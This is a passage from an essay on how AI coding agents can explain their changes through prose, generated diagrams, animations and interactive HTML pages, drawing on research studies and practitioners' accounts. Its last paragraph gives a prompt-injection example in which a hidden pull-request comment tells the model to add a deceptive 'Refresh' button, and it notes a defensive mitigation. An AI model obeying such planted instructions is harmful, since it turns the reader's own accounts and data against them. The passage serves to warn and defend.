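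Jahchan and colleagues found a similar loss in an example from the Plain English Campaign, which turned a long sentence about "high-quality learning environments" into "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." The new sentence left out universities, private tutoring and the idea that learning is ongoing. STEMG maintains that its standard doesn't change a text's meaning when writers use it correctly, but correct use requires advanced English and a good knowledge of the subject. ASD's *Tools for STE* cautions that some software tools make suggestions that may not reflect the standard's intent. Because simplifying a text can lose some of its meaning, Karpathy's advice to apply the rules only 80% of the way is sensible, and so is keeping the original report where the reader can compare the two.

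### The limits of text

The clearer version of the MenuGen report is nearly twice as long, and a full explainer would add background and examples. Length becomes a serious problem for changes like Toub's cleanup, which touched 112 files. flpbalada's prompt has the model explain every changed file, so it would produce 112 explanations, most of them nearly identical. A literate diff could describe the files in two groups, those where the agent deleted the old condition and those where it replaced the condition with a simpler one. That might fit on a page, but the reader would have to trust that every file belonged in its group, and a misplaced file is the kind of mistake a reviewer would want to find.

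Summaries make this worse, because a short summary can be nearly true and still leave out the detail that should decide what happens next. "Fixed payment matching and updated old payments" would be a reasonable title for the MenuGen repair, but it doesn't mention that some customers are still missing their credits. The details a model can safely leave out depend on what the reader is about to do. A reviewer deciding whether to merge the change needs to know the exceptions, while a developer building the next feature needs to know how the app now stores payments. CopilotLens partly avoids having to choose which details to omit by putting them behind a click, but readers have to suspect that something is missing before they click.

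The writer also has to judge what the reader already knows. Martel and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who found that people with a strong background in a subject can follow a text that skips steps, while others need every step spelled out. Litt's two background sections serve both groups but make the explainer longer. A reader could instead tell the model, "I know how Stripe works but I've never seen this database." This helps with gaps the reader is aware of. It helps less when a programmer skips the background because they knew the system well last month and doesn't realize that agents have since rewritten part of it.

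Some things are also awkward to put into words, especially if they move. Willison describes an algorithm that arranges words on a page. It tries a spot for each word, checks whether the word would overlap one already there, and moves outward in a spiral until it finds room. Watching an animation made the algorithm "click" for Willison.

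## Diagrams, step-by-step displays and videos

The animation that helped Willison showed an algorithm running. Most pictures that help people follow an agent's work are still images that show the parts of a program and how they connect, or the steps of an argument in order. A model can produce an animation or a still image in a few minutes, but it can make the same mistakes in either as in a paragraph.

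### How a model draws

A model can draw by writing code that ordinary software turns into a picture. In SVG, a text format for images, the model gives the position of every box, line and word. Mermaid, which *MermaidSeqBench* (2025) uses to test models, is simpler. The model types something like "Login --> Account", and a separate program positions the two boxes and the arrow. For a chart, the model can write a short script that plots the numbers.

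The other way is to use an image model, which generates the pixels directly. *CAGE* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 400 diagrams for schools, using models that are now old. When GPT-4o wrote code, 97% of the labels appeared exactly as requested, but raters gave the pictures only 2.1 out of 5 for visual appeal. GPT-4o's image generator scored 4.2 for appeal and got 74% of the labels right. The best of three open image models got 19% right, with errors like "Mitochondra". When a script includes the label "Mitochondria", the font software prints exactly that word, while an image model has to paint something that resembles it.

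Correct spelling is only a small part of accuracy, though. A Mermaid file can contain a labeled arrow between two unrelated parts of a program. Such an arrow is easier to check in code, because a person can search the file for it and a program can compare the list of arrows with another list. *DiagramEval* (2025) scores diagrams this way, by extracting the boxes and links from the SVG. It also shows how bad some generated diagrams were a year ago, since the researchers couldn't extract any links from 61 of the 361 they tested.

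### What a diagram can show

Prose presents facts one after another, so readers who need two facts together may have to search for them. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon argued that a diagram can save readers this search by putting related information in the same place.

MenuGen's payment bug is a good candidate for a diagram. A diagram of the old program would have a box for the customer's Google login and another for the Stripe payment, connected only by an email address. It would show that the payment reaches the customer only if the two addresses match. A second diagram beside it could show the new version, where the permanent user ID connects the two boxes. The written reports contain the same facts, but readers have to work out how they connect.

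Diagrams can also show the order of events. A sequence diagram gives each part of a system its own column and shows the messages between them in order, from top to bottom. A reviewer could see at a glance that the app looks for the customer's account only after Stripe has taken the money.

Exceptions are harder to draw. The script that repaired MenuGen's old payments skipped those that matched more than one account. An arrow from "old payments" to "user ID" would be wrong for the skipped payments unless the model added a label or a separate box for them.

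### How diagrams go wrong

Under the strict test in *GVR-Coder* (2026), a diagram based on a text passes only if everything in it comes from the text, nothing important is missing, and its connections match those in the text. Generated diagrams of software can fail every part of this test. In *CIAO* (2026), developers considered a model's documentation of code accurate overall, but one complained that a diagram left out some of the program's classes (units that many programs are divided into), and another that a diagram had arrows "that should not exist". A research review, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), lists the same faults and finds them particularly in complex tasks. *Code2UML* (2026) tested diagrams of twelve codebases in four programming languages and found that a project's size had more effect than its language on how much of the project a diagram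 captured.

A reader who knows the system can see an invented arrow in a diagram and may object to it, but a missing box is much harder to notice, like the files that Toub's agent failed to search.

A diagram can also be accurate but at the wrong level of abstraction. Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation*, had models and agents draw 4,137 architecture diagrams of 340 open-source projects. Nearly all the diagram code worked, but the diagrams tended to show details of the code instead of the main parts of the system. The coding agent Claude Code, running a model from 2024, did worst. Two reviewers judged the level of detail unacceptable in 82% of a sample of its diagrams. The researchers' own tool, ArchView, tells the model what the diagram is for and how detailed it should be, and the reviewers were fully satisfied with the level of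 detail in half of its diagrams. It therefore seems sensible to tell a model what you want to find out, instead of just asking for "a diagram of this codebase".

The most thorough test of recent models is Code2FigureBench, which *Code2Figure* (Kawada, Morita and colleagues, 2026) built from 550 computer science papers whose authors had released their code. It tests whether a diagram still matches the code after the code changes. For example, the researchers edited a program to multiply two quantities instead of adding them, and had each system draw the program before and after the edit. An AI judge then used each diagram to answer a multiple-choice question about that step, and the system got credit only if both answers were right. Half of the 3,300 edits rewrote the code without changing what it did, so the answer should have stayed the same.

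They also asked for diagrams at several levels of detail and used checklists to see whether each one contained what it should. These are some of the results:

| Method | Followed the code | Overview checklist | Full-detail checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchview, an ordinary program that traces operations | 84.3% | 1.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, generating pixels | 60.5% | 74.7% | 36.4% |
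| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing SVG | 63.7% | 57.1% | 44.2% |
| Code2Figure | 87.2% | 86.7% | 79.1% |

Although GPT-6.1 Sol and the image model are recent, for more than a third of the edits at least one of their two drawings was wrong, unreadable or missing the step in question. Image models often attached arrows to the wrong box or pointed them the wrong way. Writing SVG was only slightly better than generating pixels, so using code helps much less with meaning than with spelling. The traditional program was much more faithful, but it was useless for an overview because it draws every operation.

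Code2Figure uses the same GPT-6.1 Sol model more carefully. The model first lists the parts of the method and the connections between them, and cites the lines of code that support each one. A separate call to the model checks the citations and looks for omissions. Ordinary software lays out the picture only after this check. Removing the citation check lowered the score for following the code from 87.2% to 71.8%. Each figure takes about five minutes and costs $0.44. Even after the checks, an AI judge found that the cited code did not fully support about 5% of the parts and 6% of the connections. The benchmark uses finished code from published papers, which may be easier to draw than a project that agents are still changing.

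Diagrams made by people aren't always reliable either. Kawada and colleagues compared the papers' own figures with the released code and found that 31.5% of the figures contradicted the code at least once. One figure, for example, added a quantity that the code subtracted. Only 2.5% of the figures contradicted the text of the paper.

This is a problem for tests that use human diagrams as the answer key. In *ArchAgent* (Pan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 30 senior engineers compared generated diagrams of eight large projects with the official ones. They marked every box and arrow as true or false and added any that were missing. The paper's tool scored 0.966 on a scale where 1 means nothing invented and nothing omitted, against 0.860 for DeepWiki, a popular documentation service. These high scores measure agreement with the official diagrams, which may be out of date. Sathvika and colleagues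 cite an analysis of 15,000 architecture diagrams which found that 75% were never updated after they were created.

A diagram's appearance is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) warns that a scientific picture can closely resemble the correct one and still contain a critical error. *AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found some trade-off between logic and looks, because extra text and a more complex layout can make a figure more accurate but less attractive. Someone who asks for a cleaner diagram may therefore lose a label that noted an exception.

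### Checking a solution step by step

An accurate picture is useful for oversight only if it helps people notice errors in the work. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The room is 60 inches (5 feet) by 120 inches (10 feet), so the correct answer is 50 square feet.

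The researchers used an existing set of solutions with nine kinds of planted errors, including wrong calculations, missing steps, contradictions and faulty unit conversions. They selected 50 solutions with each kind of error and 50 correct ones, all between four and seven steps long. A faulty solution to the bathroom problem might convert 60 inches to 6 feet and get 60 square feet.

To show each of the 500 solutions in four formats, the researchers first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet break each one into tagged pieces. The tags marked the facts in the problem, the reasoning steps, formulas, calculations and results, and the step with the planted error. A model then produced each web page by combining a tagged solution with a fixed template, making 2,000 pages in all.

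The plain format was ordinary text. The second format divided the text into steps that the reader could move through with buttons. The third presented the solution as lines of simplified code. The fourth was a graph in which each number had its own box and arrows showed which numbers it came from. The last three formats, which were interactive, put the problem and a short summary on the left and the solution on the right, and gave each quantity the same color wherever it appeared.

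The researchers recruited 129 students from two American universities and excluded four who answered unusually quickly or slowly. Each of the remaining 125 saw ten solutions in one randomly assigned format. They had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step.

| Format | Judged correctly | Identified the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
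| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Every interactive format was significantly better than plain text at helping people judge the solutions and find the faulty step. No two formats differed significantly in time, so the time differences could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is very unlikely for three different measurements. At least some of these figures are probably misprints, though the separate comparisons between formats do differ.

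Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. The researchers chose this ratio to cover all nine kinds of error without tiring people, since a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions. But a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than the average in any format, so the first column of results is hard to interpret. The second column is more informative because it is hard to guess which of several steps is wrong, and this column shows a bigger gap between the graph and plain text. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. It also doesn't show how well people would do if most solutions were correct, when they might check less carefully.

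The graph itself may not explain the advantage over plain text, because the graph version also had the summary, the colors and the buttons, which the plain text lacked. The interactive text had these features too, and the graph's lead over it was not significant. A model could add most of them to a written explainer without drawing anything.

The most important limitation is that the pages were designed to preserve every error. If a solution gave 60 inches as 6 feet, all four formats were supposed to repeat the mistake, and the tag marked which step the model should leave wrong. A model explaining its own work has no such tag. It might draw a single box labeled "convert to feet", or put the correct number in the graph while the wrong one remained in the work. A student could study that graph perfectly and still miss the error. The experiment is good evidence that a clearer display helps people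 find the errors it shows, but it doesn't test displays that leave errors out. The researchers also don't report checking whether the 2,000 pages preserved the errors.

The students could also do the mathematics themselves, an advantage over most people who oversee agents. Anyone who doubts that 60 inches is 6 feet can work it out, but someone looking at a graph of an unfamiliar payment system may not know which arrows might be wrong.

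### A map of a project that an agent is changing

Programmers have a longer task than checking one solution, because an agent keeps making changes. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave them a map of the project that updates as the agent works. A model reads the code and divides the project into at most eight modules by function. Labelled arrows, such as "feeds into", connect the modules. Modules blink while the agent reads or edits their files, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the programmer's next request. Clicking a module shows its features, and programmers can use the map to request changes.

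The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with a chat window alone or with the map as well. Both groups used the same agent to make three changes to a program that converts Markdown to HTML, with 15 minutes for each change. The second and third changes built on what the agent had already done. Afterwards, the developers answered questions about the project while still able to look at the code and, if they had been given it, the map.

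The map made no clear difference to how well participants understood the features the agent had just built for them. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, which is low for people who had finished the work minutes earlier and could look things up. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

The map may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points on these questions. The group with the map earned 37 for knowing how parts of the program related to each other and 7 for knowing exactly where something was in the code. The other group earned 27 and 17. You might expect this from a map that shows relationships and hides files, and relationships are probably more useful to know, because it's easy to search for a location. But the difference is uncertain, and some people may have read the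 relationships off the map during the test.

The developers with the map also worked at a steadier pace. Their median time was about ten minutes for each change, while the others' was 9.5 minutes for the first, 14.5 for the second and 11.9 for the third. Chou and colleagues suggest that the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. However, they hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs a targeted replication.

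The map offered little protection against careless approval. All eight people who had it admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Of the 19 updates that named the affected modules, six were followed by someone opening one of those modules before their next request, and another three by someone investigating one through the search box. The eight made 43 of their 47 requests in the chat window, and wanted diffs and tests for checking the code. Every attempt passed the tests that came with the tasks, and people in both groups described pasting the instructions straight into the chat. They could do well without understanding the project, so there was little for the map to improve.

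Another tool draws the agent's run instead of the project. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people used graphs of coding agents' runs to answer questions about what the agents had done, and got 21 of 25 answers right. They preferred the graphs to a text-based viewer, but the researchers acknowledge that the tasks may have favored visual search. A graph of the run could be useful alongside a map of the project. It might have shown Toub's reviewers which folders the agent had searched, which they couldn't have learned from the finished code or a diagram of it.

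### How a model makes a video

A model can make an animated explainer the same way it makes a diagram, by writing code. The usual tool is Manim, a programming library that began as the software behind 3Blue1Brown's animations. A Manim script can, for example, make a triangle appear on the left, rotate and then move to the right.

*Code2Video* (2025) divides the work between three agents. The first turns a topic into a scene-by-scene storyboard and finds any images it needs. The second writes Manim code for the scenes and fixes it when it fails to run. The third checks the rendered pictures and adjusts the layout. For a narrated video, a model also writes a script, a speech program reads it aloud, and the system has to match the timing of the words to the pictures before joining the scenes.

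*TheoremExplainAgent* (2025) produced animated explanations of theorems in mathematics and science, and found that planning matters a lot for longer videos. The layout of objects on the screen was still a problem. The videos also exposed flaws in a model's reasoning that its written explanations didn't reveal. This is an argument for asking for a picture even if you don't need one, because a model can be vague about how two shapes fit together when it writes about them, but has to choose a position for each one when it animates them.

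Later systems are quicker and more reliable. *See Before You Code* (2026) presents OmniManim, which plans where objects will go before writing the code. Using GPT-5.4, OmniManim scored 0.986 for producing code that runs, compared with 0.923 for Code2Video's method, and 0.931 on one layout measure, compared with 0.742. It can make a video in 72 seconds by writing and rendering the scenes at the same time. TheoremExplainAgent did better on a few other measures.

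It is harder to tell whether anyone learns from these videos. Code2Video introduced TeachQuiz, a score that tries to measure this without human participants. The researchers make an AI model "unlearn" a topic, quiz it, show it the video and quiz it again. The video's score is the model's improvement between the two quizzes. *Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories* (2026) reports that Code2Video's agents achieved a 40% gain on this kind of measure over models that wrote the animation code directly.

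TeachQuiz can detect a video that leaves out the main idea. But the model watching the video doesn't get bored or lose track when a scene moves too fast, and it may learn a fact from a caption that a person would miss. A high score therefore shows that the information is in the video, but it is much weaker evidence that a tired reviewer would absorb it.

Other scores come from an AI judge. *ManimCode* (2026) uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate each video, sampled at two frames per second, from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, correctness and visual clarity. The judge is given the request but not the code behind the animation. This is reasonable for a video about a famous theorem, which the judge probably learned in training. It would work less well for a video about last night's change to MenuGen, because a judge that wasn't also given the change couldn't detect that the video had left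 out the customers with two accounts.

There is less evidence from people. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) tested FastPerson, an AI tool that helps people get through videos faster. Its users answered 71% and 67% of the questions about two videos correctly, against 70% and 63% for people who used an ordinary player. The differences weren't significant, so users apparently saved time without learning much less. But FastPerson works from existing videos, and a model that writes its own script has many more chances to get something wrong.

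### When a moving picture is better

Karpathy prefers video because, he argues, so much of the brain deals with vision. In the post that Pike quotes, Karpathy adds that people prefer to talk to AI but to receive its answers visually.

Reading also uses the visual system, so the size of that system doesn't show that a video is better than a page of text. Much of a narrated video's content is spoken, and Pike points out that people read faster than they listen. Pike argues for visual answers partly because people notice a lag of more than about a fifth of a second in a spoken conversation but will wait around a second for something to appear on a screen. A custom video takes much longer than that, so it is better suited to someone who has set aside time to study a change than to someone in the middle of a conversation.

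Psychologists have compared animations with still pictures for decades, and their results favor animation less than Karpathy's ranking would suggest. *Animation: can it facilitate?* (Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt, 2002) reviewed experiments in which animation appeared to help people learn, and found that many of the comparisons were unfair. The animation often showed details that the still pictures left out, or let learners interact with it when those given still pictures could only look.

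They proposed that a good graphic must meet two conditions. Its structure should match the structure of what people need to understand, which makes movement a natural way to show change over time. People also have to be able to perceive it accurately, and animations are often too fast or complicated for that. They added that people tend to think of continuous events as a series of separate steps, so a row of still pictures may match their thinking better than a film.

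Later reviews that combined many experiments found that animation had a modest advantage over still pictures. *Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Tim Höffler and Detlev Leutner, 2007) put the advantage at 0.37 standard deviations across 26 studies, with much larger benefits for learning physical procedures. *Does animation enhance learning?* (Sandra Berney and Mireille Bétrancourt, 2016) found an average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations across 61 studies, enough to move a typical learner from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Most of its 140 comparisons showed no significant difference, and still pictures did better in about a tenth.

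These reviews compare moving pictures with still ones. An experiment by Richard Mayer, Mary Hegarty and colleagues, *When Static Media Promote Active Learning* (2005), is more relevant to choosing between a narrated video and an illustrated page. Students learned about lightning, ocean waves, toilet tanks and car brakes from either a narrated animation or printed text with illustrations. Those given the printed version did significantly better on four of the eight tests, and there was no significant difference on the others. One explanation is that readers had to work out the movement for themselves and could spend longer on the difficult parts. Bainbridge had a similar worry about displays that operators could absorb without thinking.

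None of these experiments involved explaining an agent's work, but they suggest when a video would be worth making. A video would suit Willison's word-placing algorithm, because the viewer needs to understand a movement in which each attempt to place a word depends on where the earlier words ended up. It would suit MenuGen's repair poorly, because nothing moves and the reader needs to compare the old way of matching payments with the new one. Two diagrams side by side allow that comparison, but a video that shows one version after the other makes the viewer remember the first while watching the second.

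A reviewer also has to go back and forth between an explainer and the work it describes. It is easy to link a sentence or an arrow in a diagram to the relevant lines of code, as Code2Figure does. With a video, the reviewer has to pause at the right moment, remember what the narrator said and find the lines separately. For most changes, a page with a short clip of the one part that moves would probably be more useful than a video about the whole change.

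## Interactive pages and disposable software

A web page can hold text, diagrams and short clips, and respond to what the reader does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Lead* (2026) identifies Thariq Shihipar as the engineering lead for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He thinks people should usually ask the agent for HTML pages instead of Markdown.

In Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026), Shihipar reports rarely reading Markdown files of more than 100 lines and being unable to get colleagues to read them. Like Willison, Shihipar values the diagrams, controls and links that an HTML page can include. In Markdown, Claude sometimes resorts to drawing diagrams with keyboard characters. Colleagues can open an HTML page from a link, whereas most browsers don't display Markdown well. Readers can also use a page to prepare input for the agent. For example, someone tuning an animation can move sliders until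 it looks right, then copy the settings into their next prompt. Markdown is easier to edit by hand, but Shihipar now has Claude make most of the edits.

Shihipar's main reason for using HTML is feeling much more involved in Claude's plans. Before the switch, Shihipar had started to read them less closely. This is the experience of one person who works at the company that sells Claude Code, and the article includes no measurements. A person can also feel more involved in a plan without understanding it any better.

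In *Be careful what you make easier*, Duke argues that a plan too long to read should be shortened. Duke compares skimming a 600-line specification in a nicer format to cycling the route of a marathon. Shortening is good advice when a plan is padded, but some plans are long because the work is complicated, and then it helps if the reader can go straight to the unfamiliar part. One of Shihipar's example prompts tells Claude which part of a change the reviewer doesn't know well and asks for a page that focuses on it.

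Without such guidance, a well-designed page can focus on the wrong thing. Willison (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for an interactive explanation of some deliberately obscure code that exploits a flaw in Linux. The page was pretty good, but Willison regretted not asking for more about the exploit and less about the Python code around it.

Miessler (2026), in *Text is Thought, and Thought is Holy*, worries that people will lose touch with their own ideas if they keep them in a format that is hard to edit. Miessler suggests keeping two files: a Markdown file that people write and revise, and an HTML page that AI rebuilds from it after every change. This would also make edits easier to review, because a one-word correction to a Markdown file appears in a diff as one changed line, while HTML diffs are cluttered with layout code. Two files seem better than one for a plan that a team will keep revising, though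 readers of the page have to trust that the AI carried everything over.

None of this is an argument against interactive tools. Duke considers throwaway snippets and playgrounds one of the best uses of Claude Code.

### Four disposable tools

The simplest of the four is the animation that made a word-placing algorithm clear to Willison. *Interactive explanations* describes the program that used it, which Claude had written to draw word clouds, pictures made of the words in a text. Claude reported that the program used "Archimedean spiral placement with per-word random angular offset", which didn't help Willison much. A walkthrough of the code explained how the program was organized, but Willison still had no intuitive grasp of the spiral, so Willison gave Claude a link to the walkthrough and asked for an animated explanation. The resulting page shows each attempt to place a word as a box,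 and Willison had little to do except watch.

However, the input was a description of the program. An animation based on a description shows how the algorithm is meant to work and could look right even if the program had a bug.

In December 2024, Litt made a debugger that shows what a program actually did. Litt was writing an interpreter for Prolog, a language in which programmers state facts and rules and then ask questions. Given the fact "Ann is Bob's parent" and the question "Who is Bob's parent?", the interpreter has to match the two and conclude that the unknown person is Ann. This matching is called unification, and Litt's version had bugs. Litt tried making the interpreter print each step, but this produced screens of text.

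*AI-generated tools can make programming more fun* (Litt, 2024) describes how Litt pasted the code for an interpreter and the record of one run into Claude and asked for a web page to view the run. The first working version took about a minute. Litt could step through the run or jump to any point on a timeline, and see which goals the interpreter was trying to solve, which rule it was applying and what value each variable had. The clear view of the variables immediately revealed a couple of bugs, and a repeating pattern on the timeline turned out to be an infinite loop. Litt kept noticing things to improve in the page, spent a few seconds asking Claude for each one, and went back to work while Claude made the change. Claude got stuck on one complicated chart, so Litt abandoned that idea.

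Claude wrote none of the interpreter itself. In the later talk, Litt sharply distinguishes having an agent make a debugging tool from having it do the debugging, because finding the bugs yourself is how you come to understand the program.

Claude had used a script to move Litt's personal website to a new framework. The script was hard to review, so Litt asked Claude for a video game that would let Litt carry out the move. Claude produced the command center, a page that showed the old and new sites side by side, with buttons that ran the move one step at a time. Litt pressed the buttons and watched the files change and the new site take shape. According to Litt, this gave an understanding similar to that from doing the job by hand, but much faster. It should also make mistakes easier to trace, because if a page breaks right after the fourth step, that step is the likely cause. But Claude had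 worked out the steps, and someone could press every button without asking why any step was necessary.

Shihipar's throwaway editors let a person tell the agent what to do next. One starts with 30 tickets, which are short descriptions of bugs and tasks for a software team. Claude makes a card for each ticket and sorts the cards into columns labeled "Now", "Next", "Later" and "Cut", using its best guess. The person drags cards to different columns, then presses a button that copies the final order as text to paste back into Claude Code. Another editor is for feature flags, settings that turn parts of a program on or off. It warns people who turn on a feature that depends on one that is off, and it exports only the settings they changed.

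People using these editors learn mainly about the decision they are making. Someone who has dragged 20 cards into "Now" can see that the team won't get to them all, and the warnings show which features depend on which. Neither editor shows how the agent will do the work.

Shihipar's prompt for the ticket editor also asks for a one-line reason for each column in the exported text. Unless the page can call a model, it can't generate reasons after the person has moved the cards, so either Claude writes them in advance or the person types them. It is better for the person to type them, because Claude's reasons may differ from the person's. Recording the wrong reasons would add to what Storey calls intent debt.

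### Learning by doing

Litt calls tools like the debugger and the command center "micro-worlds", an idea from Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who helped create the children's programming language Logo. Papert thought children could learn mathematics as naturally as people learn French in France if they had a "Mathland" to live in.

*Microworlds* (Papert, 1987) describes a microworld as a small slice of reality that is simple enough to understand and safe to explore. In the best-known one, children type commands to a turtle on the screen. FORWARD 50 makes it draw a line 50 steps long, and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees, so a child who wants a square has to work out how to combine them. In another, a six-year-old girl set the speed of some moving balls to 4, then 1, then 0, and the balls stopped. She looked at the screen for a long time, then called her friends over. Papert believed she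 had discovered that zero is a speed too, and that standing still is therefore a kind of motion.

Papert was concerned that people can pass exams in a subject without developing an intuition for it. *Mindstorms* (Papert, 1980) describes a problem in which a monkey hangs from one end of a rope that runs over a pulley, balanced by a rock of the same weight at the other end. If the monkey climbs, the rock rises at the same speed. Papert asked several hundred MIT students, all of whom had passed demanding physics courses, what would happen to the rock. Over three quarters of those who hadn't seen the problem before either got it wrong or couldn't decide how to approach it. Papert thought this was because they knew the laws of motion as formulas but had never learned to think with them.

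Doing a step yourself may teach more than reading about it because you have to choose an action, usually with some idea of what will happen, and the result shows you whether you were right. You can agree with every sentence of an explainer without making a prediction. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators.

In Papert's physics microworld, learners can go beyond interaction by inventing their own laws of motion and seeing what happens. They might begin with a turtle that obeys very simple laws and move on to others that behave more and more like real objects. Papert thought trying many different laws would give them a feel for why the world works as it does.

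By this standard, the command center's buttons are rather limited. The debugger comes closer, since Litt could change the interpreter and examine another run. An explainer for MenuGen's payment bug could let readers enter a customer's two email addresses, see whether the app finds the payment, and switch between the old matching rule and the new one. They might also try a case the explainer doesn't mention, such as two customers who share an address.

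Papert also distinguished this kind of microworld from a simulation, which tries to copy part of the real world. A toy version of MenuGen with two customers might be the best way to understand the bug because it leaves so much out. But to verify the repair, a reviewer has to look at what the real program does with real payments, just as Litt's debugger showed what happened in a real run.

The evidence that microworlds work is mostly anecdotal. The monkey problem shows that courses had failed to give students an intuition, but it doesn't show that playing with turtles would have succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people found more errors with interactive pages than with plain text, but they were stepping through solutions they couldn't change. Designing a good microworld also takes some knowledge of teaching. In September 2026, Google Research's *The future of practice* described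 a way for teachers to generate interactive simulations, with guardrails based on how people learn.

### Moldable development

Some programmers were building disposable tools well before models could write them. Tudor Gîrba and colleagues call their approach moldable development, and Gîrba's company, feenk, makes an environment for it called Glamorous Toolkit.

In *Moldable Development Patterns*, Nierstrasz and Gîrba (2024) observe that developers spend most of their time figuring systems out so they can make decisions. General-purpose tools are poorly suited to answering questions about a particular system. Moldable development therefore lets developers add a small tool with little effort whenever a question comes up.

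One example is a program that plays the board game Ludo. Digging through the program's stored data is a clumsy way for a programmer to find out what has happened in a game. A custom view, written in only a few lines of code, lists the moves in order, showing each roll of the die, who rolled it and which piece moved. In August 2024, Glamorous Toolkit itself contained over 3,600 such views, averaging under 12 lines each.

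For an especially hard bug or security problem, Nierstrasz and Gîrba recommend building a "throwaway analysis tool". Searching by hand can take so much longer that the tool saves time even if it is used only once. They advise against making it reusable, because designing for reuse tends to produce generic tools, which are worse at answering the question at hand. In *Moldable Development with Glamorous Toolkit*, Gîrba (2023) spoke of systems with thousands of tools, many of which people might use only once, and pointed out that this was "not about generative AI".

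Generative AI makes the approach available to many more people. Moldable development requires an environment that programmers can easily extend. A team may also have to start by writing software to read its own data formats, and Nierstrasz and Gîrba warn that this will slow the team down. To get a debugger from AI, Litt only had to paste in some code, describe the tool in English and wait a minute. Without AI, Litt would have made do with existing tools, because building a debugger would have distracted too much from writing the interpreter.

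One disadvantage of generated tools is that people know less about them. A programmer who writes a 12-line view knows what it displays, and a colleague can check it quickly, but few people will read all the code behind a generated page with a timeline and several panels.

Gîrba's company now promotes Glamorous Toolkit to people whose AI writes code faster than they can read it. It suggests building the tools by hand or with AI, and emphasizes that they are deterministic, so the same data always produces the same display. According to Gotopia's *Revolutionizing Software with Moldable Development*, Gîrba thinks AI is most useful for suggesting hypotheses and making tools, and less useful for giving definitive answers. For example, if you ask a model whether your interpreter is stuck in a loop, you have to decide whether to believe the answer. If you ask for a timeline instead, you can see any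 repetition yourself.

### Generated pages and human experts

Google has tried to generate a custom page for almost any request. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) announced that the company was adding this feature to its Gemini app and Google Search. The model can search the web and generate images. It returns a complete web page, and ordinary software then corrects common faults in it. An early prototype's instructions required an interactive application even when someone just asked for the time.

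To test the system, Leviathan and colleagues hired freelance web developers to make pages for the same requests. The developers spent about three to five hours and charged $100 to $130 per page, and they could use AI tools. Raters then compared pairs of results for 92 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare AI models. They preferred the developer's page 50% of the time and the generated page 35%, and had no preference in the rest. They preferred the generated page to the model's usual Markdown answer 83% of the time. Developers did slightly better on another 100 requests, mostly for information, where raters preferred the developer's page 55.5% of the time and the generated page 30%.

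The models improved quickly. Gemini 2.0 Flash made errors in 29% of its results for the LMArena requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 made none. The researchers acknowledge that the pages' code still occasionally has faults.

These are impressive results for pages that take a minute or two to generate. The developers' fees help explain why disposable software used to be rare, since hardly anyone would pay $100 for a page about one bug fix. But the raters didn't have to wait for the pages, because the researchers had generated them in advance. The study also measured which pages people preferred, and they may not have learned more from those pages. The requests included a history of tea and advice on choosing a games console, and the model could search for facts on both, but a page about an agent's latest change has to be right about code that nobody has written about before.

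### What a disposable tool costs

HTML uses extra tokens mainly for styling and controls. Shihipar hardly notices them now that Claude Opus 4.7 can handle a million tokens at once, but they still cost money. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code suggests reducing them by, for example, drawing diagrams in SVG instead of embedding images, summarizing large datasets, and leaving out unnecessary interactivity.

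According to Duke, Shihipar also concedes that HTML takes two to four times as long to generate. The extra time matters little if the alternative is an hour of searching through logs, or if you have something else to do while you wait, as Litt did. It is harder to justify when you are reviewing ten minor changes, especially if each one comes with different controls to learn.

Interactive pages also bring security risks, because they run code on the reader's computer. A page that contains customer records could send them elsewhere unless blocked. Claude Code can publish pages, called artifacts, on Anthropic's website. Each one runs in a sandbox that separates it from the rest of the site, and it can load fonts and code libraries only from a short list of outside addresses. It stays private until its owner shares it. A page that you save and open directly in a browser doesn't automatically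 have these protections.

An artifact can also fetch live data from other services and include buttons that post messages or update records there. It does this through the viewer's own accounts, once they give permission, and without access to their login details. Two people may therefore see different data on the same page. A colleague who presses a button on your page also acts through their own account, using code that perhaps neither of you has read.

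Attackers could exploit this through prompt injection, and Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* warns developers about "UI injection" in generated interfaces. For example, a stranger might hide a comment in a pull request telling the model to add a button labeled "Refresh" that does something else. As a precaution, when Claude reads a page that someone else made, Anthropic normally gives it a summary that reports any instructions in the page instead of passing them on. The safest tool for reviewing code from strangers is probably one with no access to private data or accounts.

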